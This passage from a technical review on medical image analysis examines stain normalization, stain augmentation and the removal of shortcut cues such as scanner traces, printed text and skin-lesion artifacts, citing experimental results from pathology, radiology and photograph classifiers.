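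That conclusion depends on which patches were not normalized. Kather, Krisam and colleagues (2019), who created the dataset, report in *Predicting survival from colorectal cancer histology slides using deep learning* that they normalized all their images, including the 7,180 test patches. The official download page, *100,000 histological images of human colorectal cancer and healthy tissue* (2018), offers an unnormalized version of the training patches only. Chen and colleagues used a copy on Hugging Face, *NCT-CRC-HE* by the user 1aurent, which also has a single test set. They therefore almost certainly trained the heads on unnormalized patches and tested them on normalized ones.

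If so, the frozen encoders produced identical test embeddings in both conditions, and only the heads differed. The drop measures how much worse a head performs when it is trained on one kind of color and used on another. It doesn't show that the encoders performed poorly on unnormalized tissue, or that a laboratory would gain 7 points by normalizing all its images. When Wölflein and colleagues normalized both training and test slides, they found no clear benefit.

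The size of the drop depended heavily on the encoder and the head. With linear heads, H-Optimus-1 lost 0.6 points and Phikon lost 15.8. Averaged over the pathology encoders, a nearest-neighbor head lost 4.3 points and a small network with two hidden layers lost 8.4. *Virchow* (Vorontsov, Bozkurt and colleagues, 2023) reports a loss of only 0.005 in weighted F1 for its encoder, while Chen and colleagues' figures for the same encoder fall by 12.9 points of balanced accuracy. Vorontsov and colleagues describe the opposite mismatch, with normalized training patches and unnormalized test patches, so either they prepared their own test set or they described the comparison backwards. They also rescaled the embeddings before training the head, which may have made the head less sensitive to the change.

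Part of the drop may still come from a shortcut. Kather and colleagues chose to normalize because slight differences in red and blue hues had biased their classifier. Rodrigues, Serrano and colleagues (2026) found in *Quantifying Color and Distortion Biases in the NCT-CRC-HE-100K Histopathology Dataset* that normalization made the tissue types harder to tell apart by color, but no method removed the differences completely. They cite Ignatov and Malivenko, whose classifier reached 82 percent accuracy on the nine classes using only color histograms. Some of that accuracy is legitimate, since fat is paler than a cluster of immune cells. But a head trained on unnormalized patches could also have learned accidental color differences that the normalized test patches no longer contain.

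Rodrigues and colleagues also trained a network on each version of the data and found no significant difference in performance, which suggests that unnormalized patches are not much harder in themselves. *How Good is my Histopathology Vision-Language Foundation Model?* (2025) reports that models that match images with text did 2 to 12 percent worse on unnormalized patches than on normalized ones from the same slides. It again attributes the gap to a mismatch between training and test data, because most public training data are normalized. Separating the effect of the mismatch from the difficulty of the patches would require testing all four combinations of training and test version.

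### Why the guarantee does not carry over to stain

Rotating a patch does not change its color, so averaging over orientations cannot remove a color shortcut. In the earlier example, the score m + 2c combines morphology with a color that is misleading in deployment. All eight copies have the same color, so the average is still m + 2c and deployment accuracy stays at 5 percent.

Averaging over colors would work in that example. There are only two colors, and swapping them twice restores the original, so keeping the colors and swapping them form a group. The two copies score m + 2 and m − 2, so their average is m, and accuracy rises to 80 percent, as with grayscale conversion. A majority vote would not work, because the two copies always disagree. Chen and colleagues found a milder problem when they used orientations, where voting lost about 30 percent of the gain from averaging. Like grayscale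 conversion, averaging over colors fails if the model relies just as heavily on texture.

Stain strength is continuous, and nobody knows its full range. Suppose hospital A's usual hematoxylin strength is 1, and hospital B stains twice as heavily. A model's score is 0 at strength 1 and rises by 1 each time the strength doubles. A laboratory makes three copies of each patch, with half, the same and double the hematoxylin. A's copies have strengths of 0.5, 1 and 2 and score −1, 0 and 1, averaging 0. B's copies have strengths of 1, 2 and 4 and score 0, 1 and 2, averaging 1. The hospitals still differ by 1 point, as they did before averaging. This can't happen with rotations, because a patch and its rotated version produce the same set of copies.

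A wider range of strengths doesn't help, because each of B's copies still scores 1 point more than the matching copy of A's. If the score levels off for very weak and very strong stains, a wide enough range would shrink the difference, but many of the copies would then not look like real slides. The laboratory could instead measure each slide's stain and set the copies to fixed target strengths, as Schoenpflug and colleagues did for their simulated stains. The copies from both hospitals would then be nearly the same. But setting one copy of each slide to a single target strength would also remove the difference, so the improvement would come from the normalization and averaging would add little.

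The condition on the data also fails. A patch is equally likely to appear in any orientation, so a model's expected error is the same on a rotated copy as on the original. But a patch with artificially doubled stain may be much rarer than the original, and the model may handle it worse. Suppose the correct score is 1 and the model gives 0.8 on the original but 0.5 and 0.4 on two recolored copies. Averaging all three gives 0.57, which raises the squared error from 0.04 to 0.19. When the copies are not equally typical, the argument from convex losses guarantees only that the error of the average is no higher than the mean error of the individual predictions, which is 0.22 here.

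Stain differences also come with scanner differences, such as blur and compression, which neither recoloring nor normalization removes. A transformation can blur a sharp patch, but none can fully restore the detail that a blurred patch has lost, so changes in sharpness don't form a group.

Chen and colleagues averaged only over orientations, so their small gains are weak evidence about averaging over stains. Schoenpflug and colleagues evaluated their five stain versions separately, and averaging each model's five scores would show whether ordinary accuracy improves. Testing whether averaging weakens a shortcut would require training data in which hospital and diagnosis are correlated, as in the experiment of Kömen and colleagues.

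## Removing cues from photographs and radiology images

Stain and scanner differences affect every pixel of a pathology slide. Photographs and radiology images also contain nuisance features that occupy only a small area, such as text printed on an X-ray, so they can show whether a cue is easier to remove when someone can locate it.

The experiments differ in whether the researchers retrained the model after altering the images. If they did not, a fall in accuracy means that the model relied on whatever the change removed, or that it performs poorly on images that look unfamiliar. If they trained a new model on the altered images, its accuracy shows what information survived the change, regardless of what the earlier model used.

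Suppose a classifier uses a label printed on each X-ray to identify which of two hospitals it came from, and is right 95 percent of the time. If its accuracy falls to 50 percent when the label is blacked out, the same as guessing, then it relied on the label. A new classifier trained on the blacked-out images might still reach 90 percent by using contrast, which would show that the images still reveal the hospital. A low score from the new classifier would be weaker evidence that they don't, because a better classifier might find cues it missed.

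### Color, texture and shape in photographs

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, kept their models fixed and weakened one kind of cue at a time in the test images. They removed color by converting photographs to grayscale. To weaken texture, they smoothed away fine detail with a filter that preserves edges. To disrupt local shape, they cut each photograph into a 6-by-6 grid and shuffled the squares. The test set had 800 photographs from 16 everyday categories, and 20 people took the same test. The table gives the percentage of the original accuracy that remained:

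| | Grayscale | Texture smoothed | Squares shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, basic training | 92.4 | 79.5 | 27.6 |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94.8 | 86.7 | 61.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 96.9 | 92.5 | 64.7 |
| CLIP (ViT) | 98.4 | 94.9 | 75.8 |
| People | 99.9 | 97.9 | 76.3 |

Removing color lowered these networks' performance only slightly. The first two rows show the same architecture, so the large difference between them after shuffling comes from training. The modern version was trained for longer and with stronger augmentation. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that some of that augmentation resembles the shuffling, so part of the difference may be due to the network being more used to broken-up pictures.

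The alterations also add artifacts that lower a model's score. When Burgert and colleagues pasted only the grid lines from an 8-by-8 shuffle onto intact photographs, the score of the basic ResNet50 fell to 0.54, compared with 0.07 for the full shuffle. Much of its drop under the full shuffle could therefore come from the artificial edges. ConvNeXtV2 tolerated the edges much better, scoring 0.91 with the lines alone and 0.35 with the full shuffle.

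The test photographs were also easy, because a ResNet50 had classified most of them with high confidence. Across all 1,000 ImageNet categories, smoothing the texture reduced accuracy to an average of 62 percent of the original.

Color mattered more in medical images. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet50 networks on five medical datasets, then removed color from only the test images. Accuracy fell substantially on most of the datasets, though not on chest X-rays, which are already gray. One of the five, PathMNIST, uses the colorectal patches published by Kather and colleagues, in which color alone is a strong clue to the tissue type. Converting images to grayscale only slightly reduced the performance of the pathology encoders in Ebbert and Della Corte's benchmark, but their heads were apparently fitted to gray images.

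These losses don't show that the medical networks had learned shortcuts, because the color of a mole or a blood cell can be a legitimate sign. The networks had also trained with only crops and flips as augmentation, which probably made them depend on color more than necessary.

### Camera and compression traces

No single operation removes the traces that cameras and file formats leave in a photograph, the way grayscale conversion removes hue. These traces are often invisible to people. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, tested whether 47 frozen encoders record them. They saved photographs with one of six JPEG compression settings, then trained a linear classifier to predict the setting from the embedding. With some encoders trained to match photographs with captions, as CLIP is, the classifier was right more than 80 percent of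 the time, compared with 17 percent for guessing. Accuracy could also exceed 80 percent when the classifier predicted which of three degrees of sharpening, or which of three degrees of resizing, had been applied. Self-supervised encoders generally recorded these traces least.

To test whether the traces affect predictions, Ramos and colleagues classified each photograph by a vote among its nearest labeled neighbors. When all the labeled photographs had a different compression setting from the test photograph, accuracy was only slightly lower than when they all shared its setting. Compression had a much larger effect when it was tied to the class, for example when only photographs of the wrong classes shared the test photograph's setting. A standard robustness test, which alters all the test images in the same way, would have missed most of this effect. Kömen and colleagues found a similar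 pattern with differences between hospitals.

The type of camera can also cause an encoder to make errors. Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera, and used one photograph to search for the other. An encoder that almost always found the right match could fall below 85 percent accuracy when the wrong candidates came from the same type of camera as the query.

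Cropping would not remove these traces. Ramos and colleagues covered the central 95 percent of each Flickr photograph and trained classifiers to identify the camera's manufacturer from embeddings of the thin border that remained. Accuracy was above 20 percent with every caption-trained encoder and above 30 percent with some, compared with 11 percent for guessing among the nine manufacturers. These accuracies are modest, but the border contained almost nothing of the scene.

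Saving every photograph again at one common setting can leave differences from earlier compression in place. Ramos and colleagues did not test this remedy on photographs with different compression histories. JPEG compression represents each small block of an image by a set of coefficients and rounds each to a multiple of some step, with larger steps for stronger compression. A coefficient of 37 becomes 36 with a step of 4 and 40 with a step of 10. Saving both files again with a step of 4 leaves the values at 36 and 40, so the difference survives. A step of 20 turns both into 40 but loses detail, and it can still fail to make other coefficients match. A coefficient of 27 first becomes 28 or 30, depending on the file, and then 20 or 40.

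Ramos and colleagues instead tested a remedy in training. Applying random color changes, grayscale conversion and blur while training a CLIP-style encoder made the compression setting much harder to predict from the encoder's embeddings.

### Scanner differences in brain scans

The radiology experiments on removing a nuisance feature date from 2019 to 2022 and used classifiers trained for a single task, so they are less relevant to today's large encoders. The results from retraining on altered images still apply, however, because any information that one classifier can extract from an image is also available to any encoder given that image.

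Glocker, Robinson and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Learning with Multi-Site Imaging Data*, chose a favorable case. They used MRI scans of 592 people, half from the Cambridge study Cam-CAN and half from UK Biobank, with the two halves matched by age and sex. Both studies used Siemens scanners of the same magnetic strength and similar settings. They removed the skull from each scan, corrected gradual changes in brightness across it, aligned the brain with a standard template, and rescaled the intensities to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

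They then trained new classifiers on the processed scans to identify the study. Accuracy was 97.0 percent with rigid alignment, which only shifts and turns the brain, and 98.8 percent with affine alignment, which also stretches it to match the template. Guessing would give 50 percent. Classifiers could still identify the study from maps that show only the estimated gray matter, with accuracies of 80 to 97 percent depending on the software and alignment. Some of the difference between the studies may come from the volunteers, since matching by age and sex doesn't make two groups identical.

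Stronger alignment made the study easier to identify, possibly because stretching a scan requires the software to interpolate between its original points.

Glocker and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict a person's sex, and varied how sex and study went together:

| Data | Rigid alignment | Affine alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Both studies, matched by age and sex | 82.6% | 79.7% |
| Women from Cam-CAN, men from UK Biobank | 94.6% | 99.0% |
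| Trained on Cam-CAN, tested on UK Biobank | 81.4% | 73.7% |
| Trained on UK Biobank, tested on Cam-CAN | 78.0% | 62.2% |

In the second row, sex and study are completely tied in both the training and the test data. The 99.0 percent is almost the same as the accuracy for identifying the study, so the classifier had probably learned to tell the studies apart and little else. Glocker and colleagues did not run a test with the pairing reversed, which would have confirmed this.

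The affine column also shows that standardization can reduce accuracy at the other site. Men's brains are larger on average, and stretching every brain to the same template removes that difference. The classifiers lost a feature that works at both sites, while the differences between the scanners remained, so their accuracy at the other site fell by 8 to 16 points.

### Race in chest X-rays

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, studied patients' self-reported race, which radiologists generally believe they can't see in an X-ray. A network trained to predict it from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays, reached an AUROC of 0.98. The researchers then degraded the images in many ways to find out where the information was.

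An earlier version, *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), describes which of these tests used a retrained network and gives some of the detailed results. The ranges below cover Asian, Black and White patients, except in the first row, which is for Black patients:

| Change to the X-ray | Network | AUROC for race |
|---|---|---|
| Brightest pixels clipped, to hide bone density | Retrained | 0.96 |
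| Reduced to 160 × 160 pixels | Retrained | 0.95–0.96 |
| Reduced to 8 × 8 pixels | Retrained | 0.68–0.72 |
| Random noise added | Fixed | 0.74–0.80 |
| Blurred | Fixed | 0.64–0.72 |
| Lungs removed | Fixed | 0.85–0.87 |
| Everything except the lungs removed | Fixed | 0.68–0.74 |

The rows for blurring and for 8 × 8 pixels show why retraining matters. The fixed network did about as well on blurred X-rays as a retrained network did on 8 × 8 images. Unless the blur was extreme, the blurred X-rays contained far more information about race than the fixed network could use. Its low score may be largely due to the images being unfamiliar, so it doesn't show that blurring removed most of the information.

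Filtering out only the fine detail or only the broad structure also failed to hide the patient's race, because either was enough to predict it. Gichoya and colleagues trained some new networks on X-rays without fine detail and others on X-rays without broad structure. Those trained without fine detail predicted race well until the images were visibly very blurred. Those trained without broad structure still predicted it well when the radiologists among the researchers could not tell that the picture was an X-ray.

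Gichoya and colleagues conclude that removing race from the images may be impossible. Their evidence is strong for the simple filters they tried, but they did not measure how well a network could still diagnose disease from the degraded images, so it remains unknown how much removing more information would impair diagnosis. They also note that their experiments did not establish any new differences in accuracy between racial groups. A classifier need not depend on a characteristic that its embeddings record, as Kim and colleagues found for sex.

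It is also uncertain what the networks recognize. Age, sex, disease and body build together predicted race with an AUROC of only 0.65, so these known differences alone don't explain the result. But when Gichoya and colleagues trained a network on data in which disease was equally distributed, its AUROC was 0.75, far below the original, though a smaller training set could account for part of that drop. On ultrasound videos of the heart, *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022) found that predictions of race were less accurate and did not carry over well to another institution. The paper attributes these predictions to known differences between the patient groups. A feature that consists of many such differences is especially hard to delete, because each may also matter for the diagnosis.

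### Masking everything but the lungs

Printed text is easier to remove. In *Impact of lung segmentation on the diagnosis and explanation of COVID-19*, Teixeira, Pereira and colleagues (2020) combined chest X-rays from eight sources. Most of the COVID-19 cases came from one collection and most of the healthy lungs from another, RSNA, so an image's source was a good predictor of its diagnosis. Many images also had printed notes such as "AP Portable", which indicates a portable machine. Hospitals use these machines for patients who are too ill to stand.

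The researchers trained one network to outline the lungs and removed everything outside the outline. They then retrained three standard classifiers on the lung-only images, so their experiment tests what information survives masking. Classifiers trained to identify an image's source had an F1 score of 0.93 on full images and 0.78 on lung-only images. Masking therefore removed some of the information about the source, but the F1 score for recognizing RSNA images was still 0.91. The notes outside the lungs can't explain that score, because masking removed them. Contrast and sharpness inside the lungs might explain it, and so might the diagnosis, because so many of the RSNA images showed healthy lungs.

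The best F1 for detecting COVID-19 fell from 0.94 on full images to 0.83 on images of the lungs alone. Teixeira and colleagues consider the lower score more realistic. Heat maps give some evidence for this, because they show that the full-image classifiers often relied on the upper corners, where the notes usually are. But the score could also have fallen because useful information outside the lungs was removed or because the lung outlines contained errors.

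Testing both kinds of classifier on COVID-19 images from a new source would help decide between these explanations. Teixeira and colleagues ran this test with lung-only images but not with full images. The average F1 was 0.74 and the AUROC reached 0.90, which suggests that the classifiers had learned something about the disease, though RSNA images appeared in both training and testing. Without scores for full images, we can't tell whether masking improved accuracy on the new source.

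### Muting features in skin images

*Test-Time Selection for Robust Skin Lesion Analysis* (Bissoto, Barata and colleagues, 2023) reports more success without retraining. Close-up photographs of moles often include rulers, ink marks, colored patches or dark corners, and a classifier can learn to associate these with melanoma. The researchers split a public collection so that the correlation between these artifacts and the diagnosis was reversed between the training and test images. A classifier that relies on the artifacts therefore does badly on the test images.

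Their method keeps the network's weights fixed and uses points that someone has placed on the image, half on the mole and half on the background or the artifacts. The last layer of the feature extractor produces many channels, each a coarse map of how strongly some feature appears at each location. For each channel, the method adds up the values at the mole points (P) and at the other points (N) and computes

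S = αP − (1 − α)N,

where α sets the relative weight of the two. It keeps the 10 percent of channels with the highest scores and sets the rest to zero. With α at 0.4, a channel with a value of 3 on the mole and 1 on a ruler scores 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. One with 2 on the mole and 4 on the ruler scores −1.6, so the method would drop it first. The existing classifier head then makes its prediction from the channels that remain.

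In terms of the places to intervene, this changes the embedding rather than the image. Bissoto and colleagues compared it with NoiseCrop, which changes only the test image by replacing everything around the mole with random noise. Both used the same kind of fixed, biased classifier:

| Method | Information from a person | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging over 50 altered copies | None | 0.584 |
| NoiseCrop | Full outline of the mole | 0.727 |
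| Muting channels | One point on the mole, one on the background | 0.682 |
| Muting channels | 20 points on the mole, 20 on the background | 0.733 |
| Muting channels | 20 points on the mole, 20 on artifacts | 0.750 |

Averaging did little better than chance, which is unsurprising because most altered copies of a photograph with a ruler still contain the ruler. Two automatic methods that adapt a model to its test images scored no better, at 0.567 and 0.541, but they work best with large batches and were given one image at a time here. NoiseCrop's result shows that editing the test image can substantially reduce the harm from a learned shortcut.

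Bissoto and colleagues' results suggest that classifiers trained on the most biased data do not rely entirely on the biases, although their paper says they do. Neither method taught the network anything new, so an AUROC of 0.75 means that the network had already learned useful features of the mole, which the artifacts normally outweighed. In the earlier example with morphology and color, the network is more like the classifier with the score m + 2c than the one with the score 2c.

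A person has to mark points on every image. One pair of points takes little time, but the best result required 40 points and someone who knew which objects were artifacts. The researchers placed the artifact points by hand and sampled the others at random from outlines of the moles, so they did not test how well busy doctors would place them. They also left hair and gel bubbles unmarked because a few points can't describe them.

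### When the cue is in one place

To test whether the cue had a single location, Gichoya and colleagues divided each chest X-ray into nine squares and trained new networks to distinguish White patients from others. Banerjee and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.90 or 0.91 when any one square was blanked out. When only one square was visible, the AUROC was between 0.81 and 0.88 for six of the nine. If a marker in one corner had carried all the information, the AUROC would have fallen to about 0.5, or chance, both when that corner was blanked out and when any other square was shown alone.

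Removing a cue at inference works when someone can locate it and nothing else in the image carries the same information. The cue may be confined to a region, like a ruler beside a mole, or to a single property, like the hue of the colored digits. A hospital's signature on a tissue slide usually meets neither condition, because the stain, focus and compression that produce it affect every patch.

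## Augmentation during training, including stain variation

Augmentation during training varies the nuisance feature at random in the training images, so that a network gains little by relying on it, and leaves the test images unchanged. This makes it an option for features like a hospital's signature, which can't be cut out of a slide the way NoiseCrop cuts out a ruler. Most of the evidence comes from networks trained for a single task. There is much less on pretraining an encoder this way (point (f) in the list of places to intervene).

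### How random variation makes a feature useless

The earlier example shows how this works when the images have labels. Morphology matches the class 80 percent of the time, and color 95 percent in training but only 5 percent in deployment. Leave texture out for now, and suppose the training program swaps the color of each patch with probability q, whatever its class. Color then matches the class with probability 0.95(1 − q) + 0.05q, and logistic regression weights it by the log-odds, as before:

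| Chance of a swap (q) | Color matches the class in training | Weight on color | Deployment accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 2.94 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 86% | 1.82 | 5% |
| 0.2 | 77% | 1.21 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0 | 80% |

Morphology always has a weight of 1.39, so it determines the prediction once q exceeds 1/6 and the weight on color falls below 1.39. The augmentation therefore only has to make color less reliable than morphology, not useless. But like grayscale conversion, it doesn't affect other carriers. If texture is as misleading as color and the program doesn't change it, deployment accuracy stays at 5 percent however often the program swaps the colors.

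Self-supervised pretraining has no classes, but a similar argument applies to matching views. Suppose the encoder's embeddings must identify a view's partner among 1,024 candidates, drawn equally from eight hospitals. That takes 10 bits, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. If both views keep the hospital's stain, recognizing it narrows the search to 128 candidates, which supplies 3 of the 10 bits. Training therefore rewards the encoder for recording the stain. If each view gets its own random stain, unrelated to the original, the stain supplies no bits, and recording it only makes the two embeddings less alike. The two stains must be drawn separately, because a random stain shared by both views would help identify the partner.

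An encoder can learn to record the stain even if every hospital contributes the same mix of diagnoses, whereas the shortcuts discussed so far require a correlation between hospital and diagnosis.

*Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction* (Doersch, Gupta and Efros, 2015) trained a network on ordinary photographs to tell where one patch lay relative to another. Camera lenses bend colors by slightly different amounts, which leaves green and magenta fringes that change toward the edges of the picture. The network could work out each patch's position from these fringes without recognizing any objects. One remedy was to randomly drop two of the three color channels from each patch.

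Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) encountered a similar problem when they developed SimCLR, a method that trains a network to match two views of the same photograph. Two random crops of a photograph usually have similar color histograms, which count how often each color occurs, so the network can match the crops by their histograms alone. Randomly changing the crops' colors produced much more useful embeddings than cropping alone.

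*Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen et al., 2021) proves a formal version of the general idea. The theorem assumes that hidden variables generate each image and that the image determines their values exactly. The content variables are the same in both views of an image. The rest are style variables, and each of them must change in some of the pairs of views, over a continuous range around its original value. The variables must also have a smooth joint distribution. If an encoder has as many outputs as there are content variables, gives both views the same embedding, and spreads its embeddings as evenly as possible over the available space, then with unlimited data its output is an invertible function of the content alone. The output therefore records all of the content and does not depend on the style.

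In this theorem, content means whatever the augmentation leaves unchanged, whether or not it matters for the diagnosis. If the augmentation varies the stain but never the sharpness, sharpness is content, and the encoder has to record it. A probe may still partly predict the stain, because style can depend on content. For example, malignant nuclei may take up more hematoxylin.

Real encoders also differ from the one in the theorem because methods such as SimCLR and DINOv2 compare the views after a few extra layers, which users discard when they take the embedding. The SimCLR paper tested a network pretrained with random rotations to see whether a classifier could tell which of four rotations had been applied to a photograph. The classifier was right about two thirds of the time when given the embedding, but did no better than guessing when given the output of the extra layers. An encoder can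 therefore record a feature that its matching task discourages, which may be one reason why the hospital can still be identified from the embeddings of encoders pretrained with color changes.

### Varying the stains of a patch

Stain augmentation separates the stains, as Macenko normalization does, and then changes their amounts at random. The version used by Tellez, Litjens and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying the effects of data augmentation and stain color normalization*, works as follows:

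1. Convert the patch to optical density, and use a fixed matrix to split each pixel into hematoxylin, eosin and a residual channel.
2. For each channel, draw a random α close to 1 and a random β close to 0.
3. Replace the amount c at every pixel with αc + β.
4. Recombine the channels and convert the result back to ordinary color.

Here are two random views of the pixel used to explain Macenko normalization, with the residual left at 0 for simplicity:

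| | Original | View 1 | View 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hematoxylin, α and β | | 1.15 and 0.05 | 0.85 and −0.05 |
| Hematoxylin, amount | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| Eosin, α and β | | 0.90 and −0.02 | 1.20 and 0.04 |
| Eosin, amount | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Color | (99, 49, 158) | (81, 44, 146) | (120, 49, 169) |

View 1 is a darker purple, and view 2 is a lighter, redder purple. All pixels in a view share the same α and β, so the cell outlines do not move. Scaling by α also preserves proportions, so a nucleus with twice as much hematoxylin as its neighbor still has twice as much. Adding β changes every pixel by the same amount, including blank glass, which takes on a slight tint if β is positive.

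The range of α and β determines which differences between hospitals the augmentation can hide. Suppose hospital B's hematoxylin is twice as strong as hospital A's. If α varies between 0.8 and 1.2, with β at 0, A's patches have strengths from 0.8 to 1.2 and B's from 1.6 to 2.4. These ranges don't overlap, so stain strength still identifies the hospital. If B's stain is only 10 percent stronger, its patches range from 0.88 to 1.32, and most of them could have come from A. Tellez and colleagues describe the goal as a range of colors wide enough to include those of the test images.

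Other versions take their colors from real slides. RandStainNA measures the average color and the spread of colors in the training images, draws a new target from the distribution of these values, and recolors each patch to match. This amounts to Reinhard normalization with a different reference each time. *Structure-Preserving Multi-Domain Stain Color Augmentation using Style-Transfer with Disentangled Representations* (2021) uses a trained network to generate the new stains. With this method, a tumor classifier's scores had a standard deviation of 0.08 across hospitals not seen in training, compared with 0.14 for ordinary color changes and 0.22 for geometric changes alone.

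### Augmentation, normalization and grayscale in one experiment

Tellez and colleagues trained 760 small networks from scratch on slides from one hospital, Radboud. The networks had four tasks, such as finding metastases in lymph nodes or dividing cells in breast tissue. Nine test sets differed from the training images in their staining, and all but one of them came from other institutions. Each normalization method applied to both the training and the test images. This table shows the AUROC averaged over the nine test sets:

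| Normalization | Rotations and reflections only | Also shape, blur, noise, brightness and contrast | Also light stain augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.672 | 0.716 | 0.949 |
| Grayscale | 0.863 | 0.939 | not tested |
| Macenko | 0.867 | 0.872 | 0.915 |
| Trained network | 0.918 | 0.933 | 0.946 |

The network in the last row had learned to restore the original colors of heavily recolored patches, much as SemaNorm does. Without color augmentation, every kind of normalization helped considerably, but none did as well as stain augmentation without normalization. Adding Macenko normalization to stain augmentation lowered the average. Tellez and colleagues concluded that normalization alone was not enough and recommended always using color augmentation. Augmentation also adds no processing time when the model is in use, whereas their Macenko normalization took 111 minutes for a large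 slide.

Grayscale with random brightness and contrast came within 0.01 of the best result. It scored lower on eight of the nine test sets, which suggests that color carries a little useful information for these tasks.

The networks trained on color images without color augmentation could perform worse than chance. On lymph nodes from Utrecht, their AUROC averaged 0.41 with only rotations and reflections, and 0.18 with every augmentation except changes of hue and stain. These networks usually gave healthy tissue higher scores than tumors, as one of the color networks of Srisermphoak and colleagues did to a lesser degree.

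This experiment is good evidence that stain augmentation helps a network cope with unfamiliar colors. It is weaker evidence about shortcuts based on the hospital, because all the training images came from Radboud, so the hospital could not predict the class. The networks had seen too narrow a range of colors, which should be much less of a problem for an encoder pretrained on slides from many laboratories. The large gains in the table are therefore a poor guide to what stain augmentation would add to that encoder's pretraining.

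Tellez and colleagues also found that the type and strength of color augmentation made little difference. Varying hue and saturation worked about as well as varying the stains, although varying the stains produces images that look more realistic.

### What to vary and what to leave alone

*Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* (Gao, Sagawa and colleagues, 2023) used lymph-node patches from several hospitals, three of them for training. In the training images, the average color of tumor patches differed from that of healthy ones, so a network could partly predict the class from a simple color threshold. The experiment therefore comes closer to testing a color shortcut than the one by Tellez and colleagues.

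A network trained with stain augmentation was 90.5 percent accurate on images from hospitals absent from training. The best of the other methods, which included general-purpose augmentations and ways of making the embeddings of different hospitals alike, reached 75.3 percent. Gao and colleagues then fine-tuned a large CLIP model on the same patches. Its accuracy was 96.0 percent without stain augmentation and 97.1 percent with it. Stain augmentation still removed more than a quarter of the errors, but CLIP was more accurate without it than the original network was with it. The benefit of stain augmentation therefore depends on how robust the model already is.

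Gao and colleagues also explain that an augmentation should be selective because some features differ between hospitals but are useful everywhere. In their data, nearly half the patients at one training hospital had later-stage cancer, while most patients at the other two had earlier-stage cancer. The stage affects how tumor cells look, so their appearance also varies between hospitals. Stain augmentation changes the color and leaves these differences in place. An augmentation that removed every difference between hospitals would remove them too.

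They prove a version of this for linear regression with unlimited images from each of D training hospitals. Let p be the number of features that vary between hospitals, and let C be the extra error of a model that ignores all of them. Without augmentation, the expected extra error at new hospitals is at least

C × (1 − D/p)

whenever D is smaller than p. In their simulations, 5 such features were useful and 500 were not, so p is 505. With three hospitals, the extra error is at least 99 percent of C, and with 100 hospitals it is still at least 80 percent. More images from the same hospitals don't lower this bound, because three hospitals give only three examples of which stain goes with which kind of patient. If an augmentation randomizes only the useless features, the extra error instead shrinks roughly in proportion to (log D)/D once there are enough hospitals for the useful features. If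 it randomizes all 505, the extra error stays at C however many hospitals there are.

A test with wildlife cameras supports the advice to be selective, but suggests that less selective augmentation can also help. Gao and colleagues cut animals out of photographs and pasted them onto other backgrounds. On cameras not used in training, the F1 score was 30.2 without this augmentation, 34.7 with backgrounds from any camera, and 36.5 with backgrounds only from cameras that had also recorded the same species. The selective version works better because habitat is a real clue to the species.

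### Color changes inside pretraining

None of these experiments changed the pretraining of an encoder. Kang, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Self-Supervised Learning on Diverse Pathology Datasets*, did so. They pretrained encoders on slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas with different color changes, then fine-tuned each one to outline and classify cell nuclei. The score, called panoptic quality, combines how many nuclei the network finds with how accurately it outlines them, on a scale from 0 to 100. These are the results with RandStainNA, which Kang and colleagues tried with a simple description of the stains in the training slides and with a more detailed one:

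| Other color changes | Simple description | Detailed description |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.86 | 50.71 |
| Random grayscale | 51.07 | 50.99 |
| Random grayscale, weak color changes | 51.13 | 51.61 |
| Random grayscale, strong color changes | 50.27 | 50.51 |

Kang and colleagues were surprised that random grayscale was effective, since gray patches don't look like real slides. It may work because the encoder learns by matching views. When one view is gray and the other is in color, the encoder can't match them by hue and has to use something else. Stain strength remains visible in both views, which may be why grayscale worked best here when combined with changes that also affect strength.

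However, the differences are small. Adding grayscale raised the score by 0.2 to 0.3 points. An encoder pretrained with random grayscale and strong color changes, but no stain augmentation, scored 51.07, which is 0.54 below the best result. Each setting has only one score, so variation between training runs could account for much of these differences.

The test also provides little evidence about center signatures, because Kang and colleagues did not test these encoders on new hospitals, and fine-tuning changed the encoders' weights, which can compensate for differences in pretraining. To isolate the effect of stain augmentation on shortcuts, one would have to pretrain two encoders that differ only in stain augmentation, freeze both, and measure how well a probe identifies the hospital. Heads trained on data in which hospital and diagnosis are correlated, as in the experiment of Kömen and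 colleagues, would then show whether any difference affects the predictions. Comparing released encoders can't replace this experiment, because they also differ in their data, size and training method. The closest result so far is from Ramos and colleagues, who studied compression traces in photographs.

### Thirty methods compared

*Benchmarking Domain Generalization Algorithms in Computational Pathology* (Zamanitajeddin, Jahanifar and colleagues, 2024) compared 30 ways of preparing a network for unfamiliar slides, in 7,560 training runs. All but one method started from the same network pretrained on photographs. The exception, labeled "pathology pretraining" below, started from an encoder by Kang and colleagues. The table gives F1 scores, in percent, on data from groups absent from training: hospitals for the lymph nodes, tumor types from humans and dogs for the dividing cells, and human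 cancer types for the tumor patches.

| Method | Lymph nodes | Dividing cells | Tumors, all images | Tumors, 3% of images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.4 | 74.7 | 77.6 | 87.3 |
| Macenko normalization | 92.9 | 73.9 | 86.2 | 86.9 |
| Stain augmentation | 96.1 | 76.0 | 87.3 | 87.4 |
| Pathology pretraining | 95.2 | 76.1 | 91.7 | 92.0 |

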